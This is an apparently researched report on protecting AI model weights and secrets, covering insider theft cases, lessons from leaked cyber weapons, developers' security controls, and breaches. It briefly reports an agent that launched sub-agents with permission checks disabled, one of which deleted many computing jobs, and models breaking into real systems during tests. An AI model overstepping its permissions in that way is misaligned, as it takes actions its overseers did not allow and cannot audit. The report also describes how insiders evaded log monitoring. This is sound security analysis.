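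The closest AI equivalent to the NSA's bundle is a model that a developer keeps for testing, without safeguards, stolen together with its serving software and attack scaffold. The software and scaffold would make the model easier for the thief to use in attacks, as FuzzBunch made the NSA's exploits easier to use for anyone who downloaded them. No developer has publicly reported losing such a set, so its danger is an inference from the older cases and from what these models can do in tests.

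A thief might also look for a developer's records of previously unknown software flaws found by models such as Claude Mythos Preview. Until the makers of the affected software fix them, a list of such flaws is a stockpile like the NSA's, and a thief could use it without running a model. The lesson of 2017 also applies to this list, which the developer can make far less useful by reporting the flaws quickly and helping the makers fix them.

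### No patch for a stolen model

The comparison with cyber weapons no longer holds once the thief has a working model. Installing Microsoft's update on a computer permanently closed the flaw that EternalBlue used, but no update from Microsoft or the model's developer can make a stolen model stop working. If victims fix one flaw, the thief can use the model to look for another.

Releasing a fix can endanger people who are slow to install it, because a capable model can work out an attack from the fix, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. In 2017, organisations had nearly two months to install Microsoft's update before WannaCry, but they might have only days against a thief with a model like this.

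Releasing detection rules, as FireEye did, would also work less well, because the rules recognise known tools and a model can write new code for each attack. Defenders would have to look for suspicious behaviour instead. According to the FBI's warning, ARTEX's agents generate noisy traffic that can raise alarms, but an attack that takes less than three hours leaves defenders little time to respond.

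In some ways, though, a stolen model is harder to misuse than a stolen exploit. EternalBlue ran on an ordinary computer, so anyone could use it as soon as it was public. A leading model needs at least one expensive server, and the attacker must still find a way into each target. Defenders can also use the same model, or a similar one, to find and fix flaws first, as Anthropic's partners were doing in Project Glasswing. After a theft, this would help only if the developer noticed the breach and gave many more organisations access while the thief was still getting the model to run.

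## Court cases and histories of staff recruited, bribed or coerced

Stolen know-how, unlike a stolen program, leaves no code behind for investigators to recognise, so most of what the public knows about employees who take it comes from court cases. These are good evidence of what left a company and much poorer evidence of what happened to it afterwards. They also mix allegations, admissions and verdicts, which deserve very different degrees of trust. In early December 2026, the main AI cases stood as follows:

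| Case | Decided in court | Still unproved |
|---|---|---|
| United States v. Linwei Ding | Guilty of stealing Google's trade secrets; espionage convictions overturned; appeal under way | That he meant to help the Chinese government, or that anyone used the files |
| xAI v. Xuechen Li | A temporary order in September 2025 that kept him out of rivals' AI work | The theft itself, although xAI says he confessed in writing |
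| xAI v. OpenAI | Dismissed in June 2026 | That OpenAI encouraged a theft or used xAI's secrets |
| Apple v. OpenAI | Nothing | All of Apple's claims, which OpenAI denies |
| United States v. Abdulrahman Alfozan | Nothing; trial expected in January 2027 | The whole charge, to which he has pleaded not guilty |

### Linwei Ding and Google's AI supercomputers

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains AI models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he copied confidential files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Prosecutors eventually counted more than 1,000 files, which described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The charges concerned this technology for training and running models and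 did not involve model weights.

By June 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that mentions experience with Google's computing platform and adds, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The Wire China (2026), whose reporter attended the trial, describes Ding pitching to investors in Beijing in November 2023. Prosecutors said an intern was scanning Ding's badge in California at the time to make it look as if he was at work.

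According to the March 2024 indictment, Ding avoided notice by pasting text from Google's files into a note-taking app on his work laptop, saving the notes as PDFs and uploading those. Google caught a later upload in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google learned of the Beijing pitch at the end of that month, after he had resigned. It searched its records only then, and found the first uploads, which were 19 months old.

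In January 2026, a jury took three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. An FBI official quoted in The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out that part of the verdict in August, less than seven months later. He ruled that the evidence could not show that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The clearest link to the government was Ding's application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, which he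 made in late 2023, months after most of the copying.

The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day. The standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low for such a "systematic, brazen effort". Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the United States imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities connected with Ding.

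The trial showed that Ding planned to use the files, but not that Zhisuan ever built anything with them.

### xAI's claims against Li and OpenAI

Xuechen Li was one of the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and helped train its Grok models. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he copied confidential material from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. He allegedly renamed and compressed the files first, and deleted logs to hide what he had done. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI due to start on 19 August. On his last day, he signed a certificate stating that he had returned everything.

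xAI found the copying on 11 August, 17 days after it happened, in a routine review of logs from software designed to detect such transfers. The company says that Li admitted the theft in two meetings and in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present. This is xAI's account of an admission, in a lawsuit it brought against him. xAI also says that he changed the password of the most important account on the day it first wrote to him, and later said he couldn't remember the new one.

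*The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, reports that the FBI searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. Li then invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself when xAI asked where the data was. A criminal investigation can therefore make it harder for the owner to find out quickly where its secrets have gone.

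Five days after xAI sued, US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) barred Li from working on generative AI at a competitor until xAI confirmed the deletion of its material. OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

xAI also sued OpenAI, which it accused of orchestrating the departure of eight employees to obtain secrets. A second engineer had allegedly copied source code to his own device before leaving, and OpenAI says he deleted it before he started there. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI revise it. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) quotes her ruling that "mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient to constitute misappropriation". She dismissed the revised version for good in June. According to Bloomberg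 Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), xAI had treated ordinary parts of hiring, such as asking candidates about past projects, as encouragement to steal.

Lin was deciding whether xAI's allegations, if true, would make OpenAI liable. She did not decide whether Li took anything, or whether OpenAI's models contain anything of xAI's. Beck Reed Riden point out that the order against Li weakened the later suit, because he never worked at OpenAI and so could not have used anything there. Although xAI lost an argument in court, keeping the secrets away from a rival may have been more useful to it.

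xAI would have struggled to prove that its trade secrets had been used, even with a stronger case. Beck Reed Riden compare the case with a 2019 dispute between two makers of self-driving cars. WeRide persuaded a court that a rival had probably used its code, partly because the rival demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after a WeRide employee left and had mounted its radar in the same unusual place. AI companies release better models so often that a sudden improvement is much weaker evidence, and a stolen training method leaves less visible traces than the position of a radar.

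### Apple's claims against OpenAI

Apple's lawsuit of July 2026 concerns consumer hardware, which OpenAI has begun to develop, rather than AI models. *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (Forlini, 2026) describes the allegations. Chang Liu, an engineer, allegedly kept an Apple laptop when he moved to OpenAI, found a flaw that still let him into Apple's network, and downloaded dozens of files about unreleased products. Tang Tan, OpenAI's hardware chief and a former Apple executive, allegedly asked Apple employees to bring prototypes to job interviews.

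Apple's evidence includes messages it found on devices it had issued to staff. Apple also alleges one specific instance of use, in which someone at OpenAI asked an Apple supplier to carry out a secret metal-finishing technique and misled the supplier into thinking that Apple had agreed. If Apple proves this, it will have proof of use, which neither the Ding case nor the xAI cases have produced.

OpenAI, Liu and Tan deny wrongdoing. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Says Apple Has Only Itself to Blame in Trade-Secret Fight* reports OpenAI's reply that Apple encourages staff to keep work documents in personal cloud accounts and escorts departing employees out too quickly for them to sort their files. Liu said he had opened Apple documents only to help former colleagues who kept asking him questions. Tan said he had returned his prototypes and kept only material that wasn't confidential. These explanations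 are plausible for some of the files, since many honest employees will leave with company documents if their personal and work accounts are mixed.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder in a room that executives used for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reports that federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. They charged him with using a device to intercept conversations, a charge that carries up to five years in prison.

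Prosecutors rely on camera footage and records of what people typed into AI tools. The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* summarises the complaint, which alleges that cameras filmed Alfozan near the television in a room he had no right to enter, and that he had asked a workplace AI tool about meeting rooms and where executives were. It also alleges that someone used a chatbot account associated with his wife to ask for help building a recorder.

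The alleged foreign connection comes from a court filing that Reuters described in an article republished by The Indian Express. According to the filing, Alfozan was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia, and he looked up which OpenAI officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. Neither allegation shows that the royal asked for a recording. A job offer might be an innocent explanation for the contact, or it might have been a reward for spying.

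Alfozan pleaded not guilty, and in November a judge released him on a $1 million bond, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). Prosecutors had opposed his release, partly because a member of the Saudi military had paid for a flight for Alfozan's wife and son. His first lawyer stressed that the government had charged him under a recording law, not with stealing trade secrets or working as a foreign agent.

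OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data. This statement doesn't cover what people said in the room, where an executive explaining a new training method could have revealed an algorithmic insight. Nobody has publicly shown that the recorder captured such a conversation, or that anyone else heard it.

### Bribery and blackmail outside AI

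The best evidence of bribery at a technology company comes from Twitter, since none of the cases above includes a proven bribe. In 2022, a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, on six counts, including acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, and acquitted him on five others. Axios' *Former Twitter employee convicted of spying for Saudi Arabia* (2022) reports the prosecution's claim that an adviser to the Saudi crown prince gave him at least $300,000 and a $20,000 watch. In return, he looked up private information about users who criticised the government. His lawyers said the gifts were for ordinary work with important clients. A colleague accused of doing the same, Ali Alzabarah, left the country before prosecutors charged him.

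The Saudi officials could use the information they got without the technical skill that a buyer of training secrets would need, because a phone number can immediately identify an anonymous critic.

Blackmail rarely reaches court unless the victim has already given in. In the mid-1950s, Soviet agents photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, with other men, when homosexual acts were a crime in both countries. They threatened to expose him, and he passed them naval secrets for about seven years and also took their money. The threat worked because Vassall expected the British government to punish him if he reported it.

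### When documents were not enough

Someone who steals or buys secrets may still be unable to use them. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. He found none that had succeeded from written instructions alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built the laser and knew details that nobody had thought to write down.

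Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi extended this argument to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). American designers told them that computer simulations of an explosion were only approximate, so judging whether a new design would work took years of practice beside experienced colleagues. They also looked at how long other countries took to build a bomb. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, yet Soviet scientists did not test their copy until August 1949. Britain, some of whose scientists had worked on the American project, did not test a bomb until 1952. If documents were enough, countries that already knew the bomb was possible should have built it much faster than the Americans, who took about three years.

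The timing is weaker evidence than the interviews, because the Soviet Union also had to build reactors and produce plutonium. A shortage of material could explain much of the delay even if Soviet scientists had fully understood the design.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) avoids some of this difficulty, since the materials for biological weapons are easier to get. In one of her cases, a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, had to mass-produce an anthrax weapon that another Soviet site had already developed. The plant had the written procedures and brought in experienced staff, but still needed about five years. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, equipment and members with scientific training, but failed to make a lethal biological weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that organisation matters as much as individual skill. Secret programmes tend to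 separate their experts, which stops them from sharing the practical lessons that would solve their problems.

### When stolen designs did help

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with stolen centrifuge designs and the names of companies that made the parts. Pakistan began building an enrichment plant the next year, and within about a decade it could produce uranium for weapons. The designs spared it much of the research that the Europeans had done.

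Besides having the documents, Khan had seen the machines and worked with the people who built them. He could buy parts from their suppliers, and Pakistan gave him a large staff and years to overcome breakdowns. Libya later bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from his network, but never had a working plant and gave up in 2003. Iran, another customer, started with much the same centrifuge and took nearly two decades, including political interruptions, to enrich uranium. Stolen designs seem to help most when the buyer already has capable engineers and can keep going after repeated failures.

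### How far this carries over to AI

Stolen weights are more like a finished machine than a blueprint. Getting a secret model to run can take considerable effort, but the work is closer to installing Khan's centrifuges than to inventing them.

Weapons are a better comparison for training secrets, but AI still differs in three ways. Developers of open-weight models publish long technical reports and working code, so a newcomer starts with far more information than the Soviet bomb designers had. AI engineers also learn faster from mistakes. Faulty code usually fails within minutes, and a small training run can test an idea in a day, whereas flaws in a batch of anthrax or a centrifuge take much longer to appear. Finally, the leading Chinese laboratories already have experienced teams. A team that has trained a model with trillions of parameters may need only a few sentences describing a rival's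 new method.

AI models can also supply some of the expertise. A thief could use a coding agent to read error messages, rewrite serving software and try possible designs until a stolen model works. Such agents are trained mainly on what people have written down, which would have been a serious weakness in the laser laboratories Collins studied. It matters less in software, where much of the work is written code and the agent can learn by running it. Someone could test this by giving an agent the weights of a new open-weight model, without its code or documentation, and timing how long it takes to get the model running.

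Tacit knowledge probably protects the largest training runs best, because they cost so much that a laboratory has few to learn from. An adversary without that experience would gain more from hiring an engineer who has it than from stealing the engineer's notes. Hiring is usually legal, and OpenAI hired about 400 people from Apple.

### Safeguards for staff

A background check can find a criminal record or a false CV, but it can't predict whether someone will approach the employee after hiring. xAI's complaint states that the company checked employees with access to its data, trained them in security and had outside auditors assess its controls, but it still hired Li. Ding's first known talks with a Chinese start-up began about three years after Google hired him. Repeated checks and a duty to report outside jobs would be more likely to catch someone like him, if only because an undeclared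 job gives an employer a reason to investigate.

Need-to-know access limits how much one person can take. Former OpenAI staff told Reuters that anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work separately and that the repository does not include model weights. Tighter access might not have stopped Ding, who needed information about Google's supercomputers for his job.

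Log review has the best record in these cases, though its success depends on what the software is set to flag. It exposed Li before he could start at OpenAI, but Google's monitoring missed nearly a year of Ding's uploads because they looked like his own notes. Reviewing logs after an upload also gives the person time to pass the files on. Software that blocks uploads to personal accounts would be safer, though it would interrupt some legitimate work. Neither method detects information that staff memorize or share in conversation, and only a physical search found the recorder at OpenAI.

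Limits on foreign travel and later employment address risks that logs don't record. An employer might require staff to report trips, or pay them to wait before joining a rival. In 2025, Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was making some British staff wait up to a year. Because free models match the leading ones within months, many secrets could lose their value during a six-month wait. But a wait doesn't stop an employee from passing on secrets while still in the job.

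Trade-secret law is useful mainly when it is quick. The order against Li took effect within a week, whereas Ding's sentence came more than four years after his first upload. Sentences also vary widely, as these American cases show:

| Person | What they stole | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | Google's AI supercomputer secrets | 12 months minus a day |
| Anthony Levandowski | Google's self-driving car secrets | 18 months |
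| Chenguang Gong | More than 3,600 files, including missile-detection technology | 46 months |
| Xiaorong You | Formulas for coatings, taken from chemical companies | 14 years |

Levandowski never served his sentence, because President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. You's convictions included economic espionage, the charge that failed against Ding. Sentences for theft also depend heavily on the owner's financial loss, which is hard to establish if nobody has used the secrets. Thieves therefore get the lightest sentences when the employer acts early enough to prevent harm. Courts have even less power over people who leave the country. Khan was running Pakistan's enrichment programme when a Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, and an appeal court overturned the verdict on a technicality two years later.

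### Objections to the safeguards

The most serious objection is that employers and prosecutors will suspect people because of where they were born. Alfozan's first lawyer, William Pernik, raised it in The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026). The concern has a precedent in the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage that the US Justice Department started in 2018. The department prosecuted several academics over undisclosed links to China, and some of these cases collapsed. It ended the programme in 2022, acknowledging that the initiative had created a perception of bias.

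Foreign governments do put pressure on their own citizens, or on relatives who still live under their control, as supporters of strict vetting point out, but nationality is a crude way to find the people at risk. Peter Williams, who sold Trenchant's exploits to a Russian broker, was Australian. Rules based on access and behaviour would have applied to him as well as to Ding. A rule about relatives abroad will still fall mostly on immigrants, so it is fairer, and probably more effective, if employees can report a threat without losing their jobs, which Vassall could not do.

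Driving people away can also hand their tacit knowledge to a rival. In 1950, the United States withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, because it suspected him of communist links. It held him for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led missile development.

California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining competitors. Beck Reed Riden explain that its courts also reject the argument that someone in a similar new job will inevitably use a former employer's secrets. AnnaLee Saxenian's *Regional Advantage* (1994) credited movement between employers with helping Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston. The usual reply is that trade-secret law forbids taking files but leaves people free to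 use their general skill. That distinction is clear enough for Li's alleged uploads, but it is hard to apply to an insight of a few sentences, which a researcher may not be able to separate from their general knowledge of the field. Where the law allows them, paid waiting periods are a reasonable compromise for the few people who know the most valuable secrets.

Companies object mainly to the loss of speed. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. Open discussion also helps companies attract researchers. But a company loses part of what it gains from speed if a rival can copy the results, and some protections, such as blocking uploads to personal accounts and searching meeting rooms for recorders, take up almost none of researchers' time. Compartmentalizing information, travel rules and waiting periods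 are much more burdensome, so a developer has good reason to reserve them for the small number of people whose knowledge would save a capable rival months of work.

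## Company disclosures and outside reviews of current defences

Anthropic has published a detailed account of how it guards its weights, including which attackers it does not expect to stop. Most other developers have disclosed less, and outsiders have been able to check little of what any of them claim.

### The attackers Anthropic plans for

Anthropic describes its protections with its own scale, the *AI Safety Level* (ASL). Its strongest models have ASL-3 protection, which is not the same thing as RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, defines ASL-3 as strong protection against most attempts to steal the weights, including attempts by criminal gangs, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The definition leaves out:

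- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance with new methods of attack or through a compromised employee
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks from zero-days
- "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access

The term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because it is defined by access rather than skill. An engineer who knows nothing about espionage qualifies if their job lets them request access to the systems that handle model weights. ASL-3 therefore excludes the employees who could most easily take the weights from the threats it is meant to stop.

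The August edition kept these limits, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic wrote that no leading developer, itself included, could yet stop such insiders or states that chain together unknown flaws. Thezvi objected to leaving states out, mainly because the same report revealed Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, so a rival state would have good reason to steal Model 2.

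Anthropic keeps some models in more protected places. Claude Gov, a version that refuses fewer requests related to national security, runs on Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret work. Its users need security clearances, so a company could not serve the general public this way.

### Ten controls and six hidden caveats

Both reports list the same ten security controls.

| Control | Effect on a thief |
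|---|---|
| Egress limits | Copying terabytes takes longer and is easier to notice |
| A second employee must approve access to weights | One stolen account or dishonest person is less likely to be enough |
| Staff devices run only approved software | Malware has difficulty starting, however it arrived |
| Staff log in with physical security keys | Fake login pages are much less useful |
| Only approved company devices can log in to systems holding weights | A stolen password fails on the thief's own laptop |
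| Rules on where cloud systems may store weights | An intruder cannot simply save a copy to an outside account |
| Powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour | A stolen session soon expires |
| Separate networks for more and less sensitive systems | A break-in elsewhere does not lead straight to the weights |
| Central logs with automatic alarms | Unusual behaviour shows up sooner |
| Sensitive operations work only from approved networks | Stolen credentials fail on the thief's own servers |

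Most of these controls make stolen passwords and malware less useful, which suits a programme designed to stop criminals. The approval rule restrains a dishonest employee most, though a colleague who trusts that employee may approve a request without much thought. None of the listed controls would stop a technician from attaching a device to a server's memory. Anthropic says it plans for physical attacks, but does not describe how.

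In August, Anthropic withheld caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which. The February list marks only one such omission, in the entry on second-person approval. Withholding them is sensible, since a list of weaknesses would help an attacker, but it makes the disclosure much less informative. For example, an egress limit that exempts one busy data centre might protect very little.

The list also omits some measures that Anthropic planned in October 2024, including fake model weights that raise an alarm when an intruder accesses them and regular sweeps of its offices for listening devices. Anthropic (2026) still publishes these plans on its policy page and describes them as non-binding. It may be using both measures, and it has a reason not to disclose the decoys, which work best if thieves don't know whether they exist.

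### Why blocking misuse makes theft more attractive

In its August report, Anthropic gave three reasons to expect that protecting weights will get harder. The company keeps adding computing sites run by different providers, some with less mature security than others. Models are improving faster than defences. And each measure that makes the hosted model harder to misuse increases the incentive to steal the weights.

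Those measures include Anthropic's defences against distillation. The company is also moving towards keeping 30 days of data on its most capable models to spot misuse spread over many requests.

The argument applies mainly to adversaries who could realistically steal the weights. A fraudster who loses access to Claude will probably switch to a free model, and a spy agency that wants Claude for secret work would prefer the weights anyway. Companies that now rely on distillation and could get help from a state's hackers are the most likely to change tactics. ASL-3 does not cover theft carried out with that kind of help. Better defences against distillation could therefore push some of the most capable adversaries towards the kind of attack Anthropic is least prepared to stop, which is a good reason to strengthen defences against distillation and weight theft together.

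### The dispute over Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic narrowed the range of insider threats covered by its ASL-3 protections shortly before it first activated them. Until May 2025, its safety policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them, and called this a minor revision. Eight days later, it activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4.

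Critics later argued in an online forum that Anthropic was not keeping even the narrower promise. The policy promised protection against corporate spies, but Claude also runs in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The critics asked how many people at those companies could physically or digitally reach machines that process the weights. One reply from Anthropic's side was that this threat fell outside the policy. Another was that the policy did cover partners' staff who could touch the machines but had no authorised access to the weights, and that the company was well protected against them.

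The disagreement was largely about what "access" means. If physical access counts, the policy's promise does not cover any cloud technician who can reach the right server, and is much weaker than most readers would assume. If only authorised access counts, Anthropic has promised to stop those technicians, which is difficult when a device made from $159 of parts can defeat a processor's memory protection. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic kept its promise, because neither Anthropic nor its partners have published the relevant contracts and technical details.

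Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, approved of its recommendation that the whole industry reach RAND's SL4 and guard against insiders, including the chief executive. The recommendation does not commit Anthropic to reaching SL4 itself.

### Anthropic's security work in 2026

Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences in early April 2026, the same month it announced Mythos Preview. It said on 31 August that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that some researchers had left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer.

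Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. This complements an egress limit, which restricts how fast data leaves but not where it goes. Internal services now also have to verify each other's identity before communicating, so an intruder who takes over one cannot simply impersonate another.

Anthropic announced the changes after incidents that summer in which its models, running without their hacking safeguards, broke into real computer systems during tests. It said its own security had not contributed to the three incidents it disclosed in July, because an outside evaluator had left the test environment connected to the internet. In a follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress complained that Anthropic had not fully answered several questions, including which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach.

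An incident in Anthropic's August risk report helps explain their concern. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic was not logging that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic noticed only because of the deletions. It believes they were a mistake but has no record that could confirm this. A thief in control of such an agent would have avoided anything so conspicuous. Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have prevented the incident, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee on sensitive clusters.

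A staff member from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks in February and March looking for ways around this monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The risk report had no outside review. A trust that helps oversee Anthropic can request one but did not do so for the August edition, as thezvi pointed out.

### What other developers have disclosed

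OpenAI's public account resembles Anthropic's in some respects. In a 2024 post on its research infrastructure, OpenAI said it required several people to approve access to stored weights and allowed outgoing traffic only to listed destinations. Capacity Media's *OpenAI tightens security after DeepSeek copy claims* relays a 2025 *Financial Times* report on further measures, including fingerprint scans at office doors and offline computers for important technology. OpenAI also adopted "information tenting", a form of compartmentalisation. While it was developing o1, only approved staff who knew about the project could discuss it in shared offices.

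Other companies have mostly published policies, which are commitments more than descriptions of what is in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers commit to protecting weights from more sophisticated thieves as their models become more dangerous. The policies that three of them published in 2025 vary a good deal in how much they promise:

- Google DeepMind recommended RAND's SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or hacking, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These are recommendations, and the policy does not state which level Google has reached.
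- xAI said its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models.
- Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". That qualification leaves Meta to decide how much security is worth paying for.

Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the weights of many of their best models, so they have less need to explain how they guard weights. They still have unreleased models and training methods to protect, but have disclosed little about how they do so.

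General safety ratings do not show how well a company guards its model weights. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but those grades cover a company's safety work as a whole, so a developer could score badly overall and still guard its weights well.

### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and lone insiders. The newspaper cited two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the ratings, according to Daily Sabah.

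Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes one critic on the record, Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices. She said that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they would need against a state like China.

The public does not know who carried out the assessments, when, or whether the assessors tested the companies' systems by attacking them or only read documents and interviewed staff. A single rating can also hide large differences between a company's data centres. RAND offered its levels as rough benchmarks, so two competent assessors might rate the same company differently.

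Anthropic's rating, though, is believable even without the unnamed sources. RAND designed SL3 to withstand one malicious insider, and Anthropic says openly that it does not expect to stop insiders who can request access to systems that process the weights. A company that could stop criminals but not those insiders would be just below SL3. OpenAI has not published an equally clear statement of which attackers it expects to stop, so its rating depends more on the newspaper's sources.

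In the replies that news outlets relayed, neither company disputed the ratings. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment and cooperation with the government. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, as ProtoThema reported.

The companies now have more than model weights to protect. US officials disclosed that both had developed software that could break some encryption standards, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). The officials did not consider the risk immediate or widespread. But the software is probably far smaller than a leading model's weights, so an egress limit would do little to delay its theft. A foreign intelligence service that has been collecting encrypted messages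 for years could use it to decrypt some of them.

Rosen said that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, checking suppliers more carefully and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow research. She wanted the government to help by sharing expertise and classified information about threats. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, put more of the responsibility on the companies, which she said "could do a lot more and should frankly be required to." The two proposals are compatible, since a company can remove unnecessary access on its own but cannot easily find out which of its suppliers a foreign intelligence service has compromised.

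### Break-ins and warnings from staff

In October 2026, eSecurity Planet reported that AI agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up, had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software. Cathedral said this took less than 12 hours and that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied it had followed research standards.

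The intrusion is weak evidence about how secure the weights are, because Anthropic keeps them on separate networks. But a spy might learn from internal messages who can approve access to the weights and which researchers are unhappy. The messages might also contain algorithmic insights. If a start-up can get that far in half a day, a state's hackers probably can too.

OpenAI had a similar break-in in early 2023. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work and had stolen details about the design of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because no customer data was stolen and it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

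After that break-in, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, sent its board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, and he said the memo was part of the reason. The company denied this.

A 2025 study covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* claimed more broadly that no existing data centre or AI laboratory could stop a state from stealing weights. The study drew partly on warnings from insiders. Former employees know a company's weaknesses better than most outsiders, but their knowledge goes out of date after they leave, and some have a grievance. Their warnings are more credible here because they match what Anthropic says about itself.

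### What a developer can do after a breach

A developer that discovers an intrusion has to cut off the intruder and find out what they took. Cutting off the intruder ends hijacked access if the developer finds every way in. In April, for example, the contractors' access to Mythos Preview ended within 90 minutes of Anthropic learning of it. With stolen weights, a fast response helps only if the copying is still under way. If copying would take three days and the developer stops it after one, the thief has about a third of the file.

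Working out whether the intruder copied the whole model may take longer than stopping the copying, especially if the intruder deleted logs. A developer that cannot tell should probably assume the whole model was stolen, because the most useful steps after a theft have to begin before the thief has the model running.

| Response | Against hijacked access | Against copied weights |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke keys and close accounts | Ends it, if the developer finds every route | Stops only an unfinished copy |
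| Warn governments and likely victims | Lets victims look for intrusions | Useful, especially before the thief has the model running |
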